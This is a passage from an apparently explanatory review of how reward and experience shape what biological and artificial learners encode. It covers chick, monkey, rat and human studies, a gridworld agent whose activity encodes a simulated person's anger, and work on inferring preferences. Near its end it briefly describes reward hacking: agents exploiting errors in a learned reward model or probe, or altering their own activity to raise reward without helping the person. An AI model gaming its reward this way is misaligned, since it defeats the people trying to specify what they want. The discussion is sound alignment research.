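Smoothness is not always essential, however. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, found that chicks could learn to recognise an object from three still images of it, taken 15° apart. *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* (Lemaire, 2020) reports that, contrary to an earlier study, chicks without visual experience did not prefer slowly rotating objects and often preferred fast ones. Lemaire's study tested attraction rather than recognition, but the recognition tests also rely on where chicks choose to stand.

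### Artificial learners in the chicks' chamber

*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes a way to train machines in the same environment as the chicks, by rebuilding the chambers in a video game engine, and to test both on the same task. Pandey and colleagues used such virtual chambers to collect images from the viewpoint of a moving agent. They trained networks on these images without labels, then trained a linear probe to tell the chick's object from the unfamiliar one and tested it on a range of viewpoints left out of its training.

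Five learning algorithms scored between 68.5% and 82.6% on average, where guessing gives 50%. Untrained networks also did better than chance, and larger ones did better than smaller ones:

| Network | Untrained | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from the order of images | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from separate images | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, learning from separate images | 76.1% | about 80% |

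The four-layer network's training objective rewarded similar activity for images within about 300 milliseconds of each other, and different activity for images further apart in time. The network started with almost no ability to do the task, so nearly all of its success came from learning in the chamber. The other two networks in the table learned to match altered copies of the same image, without information about the order of the images. Timing is therefore one useful source of information about objects, but an artificial learner can do without it.

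Pandey and colleagues then replaced the chamber images with the same number of images from cameras that people wore in everyday life, which showed far more objects and places. Some algorithms did better and others worse, but overall performance was similar. For the matching algorithm, the number of different views mattered more. Its accuracy rose with more images from the chamber, up to about 20,000. An autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input, did not benefit from the extra images. An environment's usefulness can therefore depend on the learner's objective.

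### A network that never saw a face

Raising monkeys without faces inevitably affects their social life too, but an experimenter can remove faces from an artificial network's training without that side effect. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, did this with AlexNet, an image classifier. They used a face detector and two human raters to search the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They removed images with human or other primate faces, or with cartoons and artefacts that looked human, and then dropped categories with too few images left. They trained the network on the remaining 662,619 images in 736 categories.

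Xu and colleagues looked for face-selective channels in the network's last convolutional layer. A channel is a group of units that detect the same feature at different places in an image. A channel counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to any of 204 kinds of object.

| | Normal AlexNet | AlexNet without faces |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective channels | 4 | 2 |
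| Average response to faces, relative to the next-best category | 3.63 times | 1.29 times |
| Accuracy at recognising an image as a face | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy at telling 133 people apart | 65.9% | 69.3% |

Five more networks trained without faces each developed one or two such channels. In a different architecture, ResNet-18, the face-deprived network performed about as well as the normal one on both face tasks.

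Xu and colleagues measured these accuracies by training a new classifier on the deprived network's activity, using labelled photographs of faces. As with a probe, a high score shows that some combination of the network's features was enough to distinguish faces, not that the network already recognised them. The network had learned these features from other objects.

The two networks also encoded faces differently. The normal network's face channels responded more strongly to upright faces than to inverted ones, as human face areas do, while the deprived network's channels showed no such difference. The deprived network represented faces as less similar to one another and more similar to bowling pins, an object that neither network had learned as a category. Xu and colleagues suggest that the greater separation between faces explains the deprived network's slight advantage in telling people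 apart.

### Why the monkeys and the network differ

Xu and colleagues conclude that a face-selective module can form without experience of faces, while Arcaro and colleagues conclude that face patches require it. They disagree partly because they measure selectivity differently. A face patch contains hundreds of thousands of neurons that sit close together and prefer faces strongly enough to show up in a scan. A channel in AlexNet counts as face-selective even if it responds only 1.29 times as strongly to faces. A monkey could have scattered neurons with a preference this weak and still show no patch. In both experiments, selectivity was weaker without exposure to faces.

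The training also differed. AlexNet had to separate 736 categories, which encourages it to learn many detailed features, while the deprived monkeys had a varied environment but no reward for sorting it into categories. The filter for primate faces could also leave in photographs of dogs and other animals, whose eyes, noses and mouths are arranged much like ours.

A third difference is that a monkey chooses what to look at. The deprived monkeys looked at hands, which would have given their visual cortex more practice with hands and less with anything else. AlexNet doesn't select its training images. If infant monkeys have an innate tendency to look at faces, this difference would be larger in normal rearing, because the monkeys would see more of faces from the start.

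It is also unclear how much of the deprived network's selectivity came from training, because Xu and colleagues compared it with a normally trained AlexNet but not with an untrained one. The untrained networks in the chick experiments show that architecture alone can provide useful features.

### When related experience is enough

Experience with related things seems to be enough when a later learner only needs features that can distinguish the new thing. A classifier could learn faces from features AlexNet had learned on other objects, and images of a single object in a bare room prepared networks for new viewpoints about as well as everyday video did. In both cases the training shared many local features with the test. Experience with the thing itself matters more for a strong, specialised response, such as a face patch or a channel that prefers upright faces, and in animals that experience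 may also have to come early.

These experiments don't show whether exposure works through frequency or through reward. Normal infant monkeys see faces often and benefit from recognising them, and the masks removed both conditions. Hands were common and important for all the monkeys, so they don't separate the two explanations either. The normal AlexNet offers some evidence that reward for recognising faces is unnecessary, because it developed channels strongly selective for faces even though ImageNet has no face category. But its training may still have rewarded detecting faces indirectly, since they could help it identify categories that often appear with people, such as clothes or musical instruments.

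## Same stimuli, different task: how reward changes what is encoded

The masks in the macaque experiment removed exposure and reward together. An experimenter can separate the two by giving two groups of learners the same input and rewarding them for different things. If the groups then encode the input differently, the difference probably comes from the task. Wichers followed the same logic by training one agent without the loss of reward.

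### Rats that listened for pitch or loudness

The primary auditory cortex, the first area of the cortex to process sound, contains a map of frequency, which we hear as pitch. Neurons that respond best to similar frequencies lie close together. Many also respond best at a particular sound level, which we hear as loudness.

Polley, Steinberg and Merzenich (2006) tested whether a rat's task changes this map, in a study that Irvine (2018) reviews in *Auditory Perceptual Learning and Changes in the Conceptualization of Auditory Cortex*. Rats learned to pick out a target tone from other tones that varied in both frequency and level. For one group the target was a frequency of 5 kHz, and for the other it was a level of 35 decibels. Both groups heard the same set of other tones, so their experience of sound was almost identical. Both became better at their own task, but the cortex changed only for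 the feature they had to judge:

| Rewarded for judging | Area tuned to about 5 kHz | Area tuned to about 35 decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About doubled | No change |
| Level | No change | Grew |

Exposure alone can't explain this pattern. Irvine attributes it to top-down influences, which are signals from later stages of processing in the brain that change how an early sensory area responds.

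Other experiments suggest the effect is less general. Recanzone and colleagues (1993) trained monkeys to tell frequencies apart, and the area tuned to the training frequencies became seven to nine times as large as in control monkeys. Brown and colleagues (2004) trained cats on a similar task, and the cats learned it, but their maps did not differ from those of untrained cats. Irvine suggests that the map may expand during learning and shrink back later, which would leave open what preserves the skill. Most of these experiments also show only that the map and the skill changed together, not that one caused the other.

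A larger area might have drawbacks. One of Recanzone's monkeys got worse at detecting falls in frequency as it got better at detecting rises, and the experimenters later found no part of its map tuned to the frequencies they had used to test falls. The cats, however, improved at detecting both rises and falls.

*Tuning instability of non-columnar neurons in the salt-and-pepper whisker map* reports little effect of the task in mice. All the mice received the same whisker touches and tones, but six earned rewards for responding to a whisker and five for responding to one of the tones. The two groups' whisker maps were broadly similar, and their neurons did not differ in how strongly or how selectively they responded. Perhaps the rats' maps changed because the rats had to learn finer distinctions, while mice can already tell their whiskers apart.

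Reward may not be necessary for changing an adult's auditory map either. *On the similarities and differences of non-traumatic sound exposure* disputes the common view that merely exposing adult animals to sounds dominated by one frequency doesn't change how their brains represent that frequency. In *Auditory map reorganization and pitch discrimination in adult rats*, constant low-level background noise was enough to reorganise the map. The noise may have done this directly, but the rats may also have had to listen harder to hear one another's calls, which would make the change another effect of a task.

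### People paid for accuracy or for value

Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, changed the payoff while keeping the stimuli and the question the same. Participants saw two striped patches and chose the one whose stripes were closer to diagonal. In the accuracy condition, participants earned 15 Swiss francs for a correct choice and nothing for a wrong one. In the value condition, the payoff depended on the patch they chose, from 1 franc for horizontal or vertical stripes to 46 francs for perfectly diagonal ones. The average payoff and the mix of orientations were about the same in both conditions. Near-horizontal and near-vertical stripes were the most common, as they are in natural scenes.

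These payoffs favour different codes. In the accuracy condition, every mistake loses the same amount of reward, so precision is most useful where stimuli are common. In the value condition, a mistake loses the difference between the two payoffs. A coarse code for rare orientations would confuse patches with quite different payoffs, so moving some precision from the common orientations to the rare ones increases reward.

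Schaffner and colleagues describe this with the formula

J(s) ∝ k f(s)^q

where J(s) is the precision for an orientation s, f(s) is how often that orientation occurs, k is the total amount of resources, and q determines how closely precision follows frequency. In the experiment, horizontal and vertical stripes were about 3.4 times as common as diagonal ones. If q is 1, the code is 3.4 times as precise for them. If q is 0.5, it is only 1.8 times as precise.

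During training in the value condition, participants improved more on diagonal patches than on the others. The estimate of q fell by about 0.29 while k stayed the same, so participants seem to have redistributed their precision rather than increased it. By the end, q was about 0.38 lower than in the accuracy condition.

The change also carried over to another task. Before and after training, participants saw a single patch and rotated a second one to match it. After training in the value condition, their estimates became more consistent for diagonal stripes and less consistent for horizontal and vertical ones. The accuracy condition had no such effect.

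In a further experiment, participants trained with patches at only two of four screen positions, and the change appeared only at those two. Schaffner and colleagues conclude that the change happened at an early stage, because early visual areas contain a map of the visual field and a new decision strategy should have applied at all four positions. But this inference is open to an objection that Mollon and Danilova raised in 1996 and that Irvine discusses. People may learn which of their sensory neurons to rely on, and have to learn this again for each new position, without any change in the neurons themselves.

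The evidence is moderate. The two experiments included 86 people after exclusions, and several of the main comparisons only narrowly reached statistical significance. The experimenters inferred the code from behaviour and did not record neurons during these tasks.

They also reanalysed Laughlin's recordings from fly neurons. A code that maximises reward fitted the recordings better than the cumulative distribution of contrasts did, even though the code had no adjustable parameters. The calculation assumes that the reward a fly gets from food is proportional to the food's visual contrast. Nobody knows whether that is true, and the researchers call the result anecdotal.

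Precision is useful where a mistake would lose a lot of reward, which may not be where the reward is highest. Suppose that food is best when it is moderately salty, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gets worse in both directions. Foods at 0.48 and 0.52 are then equally good, so confusing them loses no reward. When Schaffner and colleagues calculated the best code for a case like this, its precision dipped around the most rewarding value.

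### Dopamine neurons and the size of a reward

The brain also encodes reward itself. Some dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use a similar quantity, the reward prediction error, to adjust an agent's behaviour.

*Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward* (Schütt, Kim and Ma, 2024) works out how a limited number of neurons with a limited number of impulses could best distinguish amounts of reward. In the model, each neuron's response rises with the reward along an S-shaped curve. The best code spreads the midpoints of these curves over the range of rewards, with more of them where rewards are common. Neurons that respond only to large rewards also have a higher maximum response in this code. They are seldom active, so their strong responses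 add few impulses on average.

Recordings of 39 neurons in mice that received seven different amounts of liquid had both features. In another dataset, monkeys saw cues for one of two reward distributions with the same average: one where the three possible amounts were equally likely, and one where the middle amount came 11 times out of 15. Neurons that use the efficient code should respond more steeply when rewards are more concentrated, and 31 of the 40 neurons did.

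The mouse neurons' curves were shallower than predicted, however, and the researchers had to fit several parameters to the data. An earlier theory, distributional reinforcement learning, had already explained some of the pattern. In that theory, some neurons adjust more to rewards above their threshold and others to rewards below it. Schütt and colleagues extended that theory's learning rule so that it also produces the other features of the efficient code.

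An efficient code for reward can leave out almost everything about the world that produced the reward. If an animal gets the same amount of juice after a red light as after a bell, and expected it equally both times, the code need not distinguish the two events. In the apple world, such a signal would indicate that fewer apples had arrived than expected, but not that a person had taken them. The code maximises information about reward, which is different from choosing what to encode about the world to earn more reward.

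### Maximising reward with limited information

One objective combines reward with the limited capacity that efficient coding assumes:

maximise E[reward] − λ I(X; Z)

Here X is what the agent encounters, Z is what it keeps, I(X; Z) is the mutual information between them, and E[reward] is the average reward. The parameter λ is the penalty per bit of information kept, measured in units of reward. If λ is zero, there is no penalty and the agent can keep everything. As λ rises, the agent does best to drop the information that contributes least to its reward. If λ is very high, it keeps nothing and treats every situation alike.

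Another way to write the problem is to set a fixed capacity C:

maximise E[reward] subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C

*Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* uses this version, but measures how much information the agent's action carries about the situation, so information that the agent holds but never acts on is not counted.

Published versions use the symbol β for this trade-off in opposite ways. Schaffner and colleagues multiply the information by β, so a high β means a simple code. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, β multiplies the reward instead, and a high β means that the agent's actions depend closely on the situation. In that version, the probability of taking action a in situation s is

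π(a|s) ∝ P(a) exp(β Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward and P(a) is how often the agent takes the action overall. Suppose an agent continues with its work in 90% of moments and stops in 10%. It then meets a situation where stopping would earn 2 points more than continuing. If β is 1, it stops only 45% of the time. If β is 3, it stops 98% of the time. Limited capacity therefore pulls an agent towards its usual action, which is a disadvantage in rare situations that call for a different one.

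Schaffner and colleagues trained artificial networks on their task to test whether the encoder has to adapt to the reward. Each network had an encoder, which compressed the images, followed by layers that made the choice. They trained a network for accuracy, then fixed its encoder and retrained only the later layers for reward. This network lost more reward than one trained for reward from the start, however large they made the later layers. The difference disappeared when they let the encoder change as well, because the later layers could not recover information that the encoder had discarded. Similarly, if an artificial agent uses a vision system that was trained on another objective and discards a sign of a person's displeasure, later training on reward can't recover that sign unless the vision system can change too.

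The same objective may also explain generalisation, since a learner that can't keep every distinction has to treat some situations alike. Sims (2018) uses it to explain the universal law of generalisation, which describes how people apply what they have learned about one stimulus less to others that differ more from it. When capacity is limited, it is best to allow the least harmful confusions, and confusing similar things usually does little harm.

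Which differences matter depends on the goal. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, give the example of someone walking to a park, who can treat all routes as equivalent. If they also want a coffee on the way, they need to distinguish routes that pass a café from those that don't.

People seem to simplify their goals too. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) reports six experiments in which people learned to pursue new, abstract outcomes. They learned worse when there were more possible goals, but better when they could compress the goals. Molinaro and Collins propose that people learn a simple rule for recognising success, which frees working memory for the rest of the task.

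However, learners do not always find the simplest useful representation. In *Minimal cross-trial generalization in learning the representation of an odor-guided choice task*, rats had to visit a particular one of two wells on some trials and could choose either on others. Both kinds of trial had the same reward structure, but most of the rats transferred little of what they learned about one odour to the others. Simulations suggested that a more compact representation would have earned the rats little extra reward on average. A learner may therefore keep an unnecessary distinction if dropping it brings little benefit.

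### A memory that holds one bit

A small example shows how far the two principles can diverge. Suppose an agent can store one bit at each step, and that its world has two independent features. Feature A is a fair coin flip with no effect on reward. Feature B occurs in 2% of steps, and the agent loses 50 points whenever it occurs and the agent has not stored it. The entropy of B is

H(B) = −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits

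and the average loss from ignoring it is 0.02 × 50 = 1 point per step.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Information per step | 1 bit | 0.14 bits |
| Average loss if the agent ignores it | 0 points | 1 point |

An agent that maximises information stores A, which carries about seven times as much information as B, while an agent that maximises reward stores B. If each stored bit incurs a penalty of λ points, B is worth storing as long as 0.14λ is less than 1, or λ is below about 7, whereas A is not worth storing for any value of λ.

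A person's rare objection resembles B only if it affects the agent's reward. It then carries little information, but missing it can lead to a large loss of reward. If the person objects in 2% of steps and the agent loses no reward by ignoring the objections, they are as useless to the agent as the coin flip and carry less information. An agent of either kind would then have little reason to store them.

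The calculation also leaves out how the agent learns that B matters. B occurs only about 20 times in 1,000 steps, so the agent has few chances to connect it with the loss. An agent with limited experience may fail to encode B even though doing so would be best.

### Does reward change perception directly?

Some researchers think early sensory areas learn mainly by predicting their input. On this view, reward affects later decision-making stages, or affects perception indirectly through attention.

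One argument for this view is that prediction provides much richer feedback than reward. A wrong prediction of an image shows which parts were wrong and by how much, while a reward is a single number. Another argument is that training the visual system directly on reward could lead to wishful thinking. If pleasant sights were rewarding, the system might learn to report them whether or not they were there.

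The second argument depends on where the reward comes from. An agent that earns points for eating real apples gains nothing by seeing apples that don't exist, because it will reach for them and earn no points. Wishful perception is a risk when the reward depends on what the agent perceives rather than on what happens. In Schaffner's networks, the reward depended on the actual orientation of the chosen patch, so a misleading code would have reduced it.

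There is good evidence that useful perception can develop without a task. Olshausen and Field's algorithm learned edge detectors from photographs alone, and chicks learned to recognise an object they had only watched on a screen. Some task training also seems to leave early sensory areas unchanged. Irvine describes a study by Law and Gold (2008) in which monkeys learned to judge the direction of visual motion. Neurons in a motion-sensitive visual area did not change, but those in a later area, the lateral intraparietal area, changed as the monkeys' performance improved. The monkeys had apparently learned to make better use of the same sensory information.

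Polley's rats are the clearest evidence on the other side, because the task changed an early map even though the sounds were nearly the same. When Yan and colleagues (2014), whom Irvine also cites, trained monkeys to find camouflaged outlines, both early visual processing and the processes that read it out changed.

Attention could explain how a task changes what an early sensory area encodes, even if reward doesn't train that area directly. *Efficient coding theory of dynamic attentional modulation* presents a model in which a later stage estimates something relevant to behaviour, such as the position of a moving target. This stage also predicts the next input and sends feedback that adjusts a limited population of sensory neurons to suit the current task. Macedo-Lima, McCollum and Caras (2026) looked for a possible source of such feedback in gerbils in *Perceptual training selectively strengthens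 top-down signaling to sensory cortex*. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area that helps to control sensory cortex, while the animals learned to detect weaker and weaker fluctuations in a sound's loudness. Signals about the sound and the outcome of each trial became stronger as the animals learned.

If attention fully explains the change, the change should disappear when the animal stops doing the task. Crist and colleagues (2001) found this in the primary visual cortex of monkeys that had learned to judge whether a line lay midway between two others. According to Irvine, the neurons' responses changed only while the monkeys performed that task, not during a simpler one. However, the payoffs still affected Schaffner's participants when they moved on to matching orientations. That suggests a more lasting change, though they may have kept attending more to diagonal stripes.

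## A gridworld agent that came to encode a simulated human's anger

Following the logic of the rat experiment, Wichers trained agents in the apple world with and without a penalty for the apples that the angry person takes. This experiment is small, but it is the most direct test of whether an agent encodes what a person wants because the agent's reward depends on it.

### The value of good timing

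The agent can move left, move right or press the button beneath it. The top of the image shows the person and the apples the agent has collected, and the bottom shows the agent and the buttons. The colours and the positions of the buttons and apples are random, so the agent can't rely on a particular colour or position.

The fence reduces the reward at every step while it is on, and it switches off after scaring the person away. Suppose it subtracts 1 point per step, and an angry person takes five apples worth 1 point each. An agent that switches the fence on ten steps early loses 10 points to save 5. One that never switches it on loses 5, and one that switches it on just in time loses only 1.

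Wichers used a deep Q-network, or DQN, a standard kind of reinforcement learning agent. Its network turns the image into one number for each action, called a Q-value, which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now. Training moves the Q-value of an action towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The constant γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

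Training with this rule could lead the network to represent anger without any label for it. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an angry person will take five apples at the next step, when it will be too late to stop them. Ignoring everything else, the target for waiting is 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, and the target for switching on the fence is −1. If the person is calm, the targets are 0 and −1. The network's hidden activity has to differ between the two situations to produce such different values for waiting. If the agent lost nothing when the person took apples, the target for waiting would be 0 in both situations, and the reward would not train the network to distinguish them.

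### Six things a probe could read

Wichers trained DQNs with various settings and kept those that earned the most reward. The probes took the last hidden layer as input and learned to output 0 if the person was angry or the fence had scared them away, and 1 otherwise. Wichers trained each probe on only 50 labelled moments and tested it on 500 others. The scores are averages over ten runs, and those for the agents' activity are also averaged over the four best agents.

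The main probe was a small neural network. A simpler probe used whichever single number, such as the activity of one unit, had the highest AUC on the labelled data.

| What the probe read | AUC, neural network | AUC, best single number |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's hidden activity | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| The image | 0.80 | not tested |
| The agent's Q-values | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Hidden activity of an agent without the penalty | 0.79 | 0.73 |
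| The image, without the penalty | 0.78 | not tested |
| Hidden activity of an autoencoder | 0.60 | not tested |

Wichers also tried to make better use of about 20,000 unlabelled moments. Compressing the agent's activity into fewer dimensions before training the probe gave 0.92, slightly worse than using the uncompressed activity. Early results from clustering the moments were so poor that Wichers left them out.

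### What the comparisons isolate

The penalty raised the score for the agent's activity from 0.79 to 0.93 but barely changed the score for the image, which went from 0.78 to 0.80. Both agents had to interpret the same kind of image and find the apple button, so general visual skill can't explain the gap. The likely explanation is that the mood affected only one agent's reward.

The two agents should behave differently, which complicates the comparison. Without the penalty, using the fence only lowers the agent's reward, so a good agent never uses it and the person is rarely scared away. The two sets of labelled moments may therefore contain different mixtures. Classifiers that started from the image scored similarly on both sets, which suggests that the sets were about equally difficult, at least for that kind of classifier.

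A single neuron scored 0.88, higher than every probe that read something other than the penalised agent's activity. Wichers concludes that one neuron represents most of the information about the person's preferences. That neuron doesn't necessarily detect anger, since one that tracks the risk of losing apples would probably score well too.

Q-values help to test whether the probe was detecting only the agent's expected reward. The network computes its Q-values from its hidden activity, so they can't contain more information about the mood than the activity does. They scored much lower, so the probe on the activity was using more than the expected reward. Q-values also depend on other things, such as the agent's distance from a button and the time remaining, which makes the mood harder to read from them. The labels may have added to this difficulty, because an angry person and a person whom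 the fence has just scared away have the same label, but presumably only the angry one is an immediate threat to the apples.

The autoencoder did worst, even though it preserved enough information for someone to count the apples in its reconstructions and Wichers reported the best of four training runs. An autoencoder has to record random colours and positions as well as apples, and its objective gives no extra weight to the apple that makes the person angry. Similarly, the information-maximising agent in the one-bit example stored a coin flip and ignored a rare loss. The result also fits Barlow's later concern that compressed codes make learning harder.

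The difference between 0.93 and 0.80 measures how much easier the mood is to learn from the agent's activity than from the image, given 50 labels. With enough labels, a classifier that reads the image should do as well as one that reads the activity. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a method by Voita and Titov (2020) that scores a representation partly by how much training data or complexity a probe needs to predict well from it. Applying this method to the apple world would show whether the advantage of the agent's activity shrinks as the number of labels increases.

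### Limits of the result

Anger in the apple world is almost a reward signal, because an angry person soon causes a loss that the agent can prevent. Most human preferences are less closely tied to an agent's reward, so training would be less likely to lead an agent to encode them.

The probe's success also doesn't rule out a network that only counts apples. One could test for this by giving the person a different limit in each episode and showing it with a colour. The same number of apples would then make the person angry in one episode and leave them calm in another.

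Other gaps are easier to fill. Wichers did not test an untrained network, and reported averages without their spread, which makes the smaller differences hard to judge. Wichers also kept only the best agents, so the conclusion is limited to agents that have learned the task well. The labels mark anger that has already begun, but good timing depends on predicting anger before it begins.

Wichers also didn't intervene on the network's activity, for example by raising or lowering the best single unit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), a paper on how to define a world model, describes interventions as an important check. The experiment shows that the penalty made the person's mood easier to decode. The agent probably used what the probe found, but confirming that would take an intervention.

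### The follow-up at AI Safety Camp

Wichers and three others continued the work at AI Safety Camp in 2020 and published the results as *Extraction of human preferences 👨→🤖* (2021). They wanted to find better ways to extract preferences and test them in more environments.

Their most successful method took part of the trained agent's network, added new layers on top, and trained the result on 50 labelled moments. In the gridworld it scored 0.91, but a convolutional network that learned directly from the image scored 0.89. They also looked for a smaller network within the agent's network that would predict the preference, by rating each weight's usefulness and keeping the best 75%. This scored only 0.73.

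The second environment was VizDoom, a research platform based on the first-person shooter Doom. The agent could move left or right and fire its weapon. A monster stood in for the human, and the "preference" was whether it was attacking the agent or an infected marine. The agent's network and the image both scored 0.82, and a smaller network that kept half of the agent's weights scored 0.75.

The team also started setting up the strategy game StarCraft II, where training was unstable and needed a lot of computing power. They ended the project after the result in VizDoom.

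The follow-up weakens one of Wichers's conclusions more than the other. The agent's advantage over the image in the gridworld fell from 0.13 to 0.02, mainly because the classifier that read the image did better, so a weak baseline may explain much of the original advantage. The follow-up doesn't retest the comparison between 0.93 and 0.79 because it reports no results for an agent without the penalty. That comparison doesn't depend on the image classifier.

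The reason VizDoom showed no advantage is less clear. Perhaps the target of the monster's attack was easy to see on the screen, or made little difference to when the agent should fire. The team did not vary the reward in VizDoom, so we can't distinguish between these explanations from the result.

### Too easy, too hard or just right

A reader of the follow-up suggested in a comment that some preferences are too easy to be a good test and others are too hard. A classifier can learn "too many apples" from the image, so the agent has little to add. Judging how sublime a haiku is would probably confuse the agent as well as the classifier. In between, there should be preferences that are hard to learn from the environment but that an agent has already learned while doing its task.

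One team member agreed, and said the team had chosen the preferences mostly by intuition and adjusted them in response to results. He added that a colleague had proposed studying what kinds of environment lead an agent to learn human preferences by default, but the project ended before they could pursue this.

The results suggest that the preference must at least affect the best action, since otherwise encoding it wouldn't help the agent earn reward. It must also be hard to read from a single image, or a classifier could detect it without the agent. A person whose patience varies from day to day and shows only in their behavior would meet both conditions. The agent must still be able to learn the preference from its reward, which gets harder as the signs get subtler.

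### Partners with hidden goals and abilities

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the apple experiment, but related experiments test whether agents encode hidden facts about one another.

In an earlier study, *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks, one each. The agents came to favour particular landmarks, and in one training run the third agent went to the same landmark in 99% of the successful episodes. Its partners therefore did not need to infer where it was going, and a probe could predict its destination by always giving the same answer.

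The same agent failed when its partners changed. Matiisen and colleagues paired it with two simple agents that always went to fixed landmarks. The three agents covered all the landmarks in 78% of episodes when the original agent's favourite landmark was free, but in at most 5% when that landmark was taken.

The researchers then shuffled the order of the agents in every episode, so that none could make fixed assumptions about the others. A linear probe on the first hidden layer now predicted another agent's destination with 50% to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. It also did better than a linear probe on the raw observations, so the network had made the destination more explicit. The second hidden layer, which is closer to the choice of action, contained less of this information in linear form.

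*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating Wichers's main comparison. It used Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and serve soup together. Partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve. The main agent couldn't infer these speeds from a single observation, so it had a network with memory. The agent could also choose which of the two jobs its partner did.

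Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with two others. One met the same range of partners but had no control over their jobs. The other had control but trained with only one partner. At the start of an episode, probes on the agents' memory predicted a new partner's speeds no better than probes trained on random numbers. Accuracy then rose for all three agents as they played, most for the agent with both varied partners and control, and least for the agent without control.

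The agent that met many different partners but had no control encoded less about its partners than the agent that trained with only one. In this game at least, being able to act on the information mattered more than variety, although the agent with both did best.

However, giving an agent control can also affect what it remembers, not just how useful the information is. An agent that usually gives its partner the job the partner does faster may remember that choice, and a probe could infer the partner's speeds from the memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not intervene on the memory to find out what the agent was using. But when they replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths, soup production recovered and the agent moved the new partner to the other job.

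A partner's speed is also an ability, whereas Wichers was interested in preferences. The agents in Overcooked all share one goal, so this experiment can't show whether an agent would encode what a partner wants when their interests conflict.

### Turning the probe into a reward

Wichers's practical aim was to use the probe as a reward. The proposal has four steps:

1. Train an agent with an imperfect reward.
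2. Use a few labels to extract what it has learned about people's preferences.
3. Replace the reward with the extracted preferences and continue training.
4. Repeat.

An agent sees far more situations than people could label. If it has learned to separate them in a useful way, a probe trained on its activity with only a few labels may classify many new situations correctly. This could help with a problem in earlier work by Christiano and colleagues (2017), who trained a network to predict human judgements and used its output as a reward. According to Wichers, their agents learned to exploit the network's mistakes unless the researchers updated it often enough.

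An agent can exploit a probe in the same way. An AUC of 0.93 means that the probe wrongly ranks 7% of pairs of moments from the agent's ordinary behaviour. An agent rewarded by the probe can get more reward by finding moments that the probe scores too high, including kinds that never occurred when Wichers tested the probe.

Wishful perception is another risk. If the probe reads the network being trained, training can increase the reward by changing the network's activity without making the person any happier. Reading from a fixed copy of the network would prevent this, but the copy would not learn from new situations.

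Wichers left training such an agent to future work, and the camp project stopped before testing one. *Features as Rewards* (2026) later applied a similar idea to language models, using probes on a model's internal features as the reward for training a student model to make factually correct claims. Researchers can check factual claims against other sources more easily than they can check a person's preferences, which makes it easier to notice when the student has learned to fool the probe.

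### Reading preferences from a room

Shah and colleagues infer preferences without labels and without looking inside an agent. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room and could easily have broken the vase, but it is still intact, which suggests that she wants it to stay that way.

Their algorithm searches for the preferences that make the present state of the room most likely:

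p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

Here s₀ is the state in which the robot finds the room, and θ is a list of weights that represent how much Alice values features such as unbroken vases. The sum covers every past sequence of events τ that ends in s₀. The algorithm assumes that Alice tends to choose actions that are good for her but sometimes makes mistakes.

Suppose Alice has three equally short routes, one of which crosses the vase, and chooses each with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. If she doesn't care about the vase, it survives a trip with probability 2/3. If breaking it has a reward of −3 for her, it survives with probability 2/(2 + e⁻³), or about 0.98. An intact vase after one trip is therefore only weak evidence that she cares. After ten trips, the chance that the vase is still intact is about 2% if she doesn't care and 78% if she does.

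The robot then adds these inferred preferences to the reward Alice specified, and walks around the vase. A robot that avoided all changes would also save the vase, but in a room with a moving toy train, it immediately breaks the train to keep it in the same place. Shah and colleagues' algorithm gives no weight to the train's position, because that position doesn't help explain what Alice did. The algorithm can also infer a task. When it finds two apples in a basket that started out empty, it infers that Alice likes to have apples there, and the robot starts picking apples.

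The method fails when Alice's actions give no evidence of her preferences. If the vase is so far from her route that she would never have broken it, an intact vase is equally likely whatever she prefers. The robot then breaks it on the way to its own goal. When the algorithm doesn't assume it knows where Alice started, it considers routes that pass the vase and avoids this mistake. Shah and colleagues also point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that preference.

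Shah and colleagues gave their algorithm the concepts, including a count of broken vases, and a full description of how the room works. The algorithm then inferred how much Alice cares about each concept. In Wichers's experiment, the agent learned its own features from images, but it needed labels for which moments were good for the person.

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, tried to remove the need for hand-written concepts. Their version learns its features with a type of autoencoder and simulates the past backwards from the present state. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, it learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. In the gridworlds, they kept the hand-written features. A door there is just a location, with nothing that would lead such a method to single it out. An autoencoder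 is a doubtful source of human-relevant features for the same reason that it did badly in the apple world.

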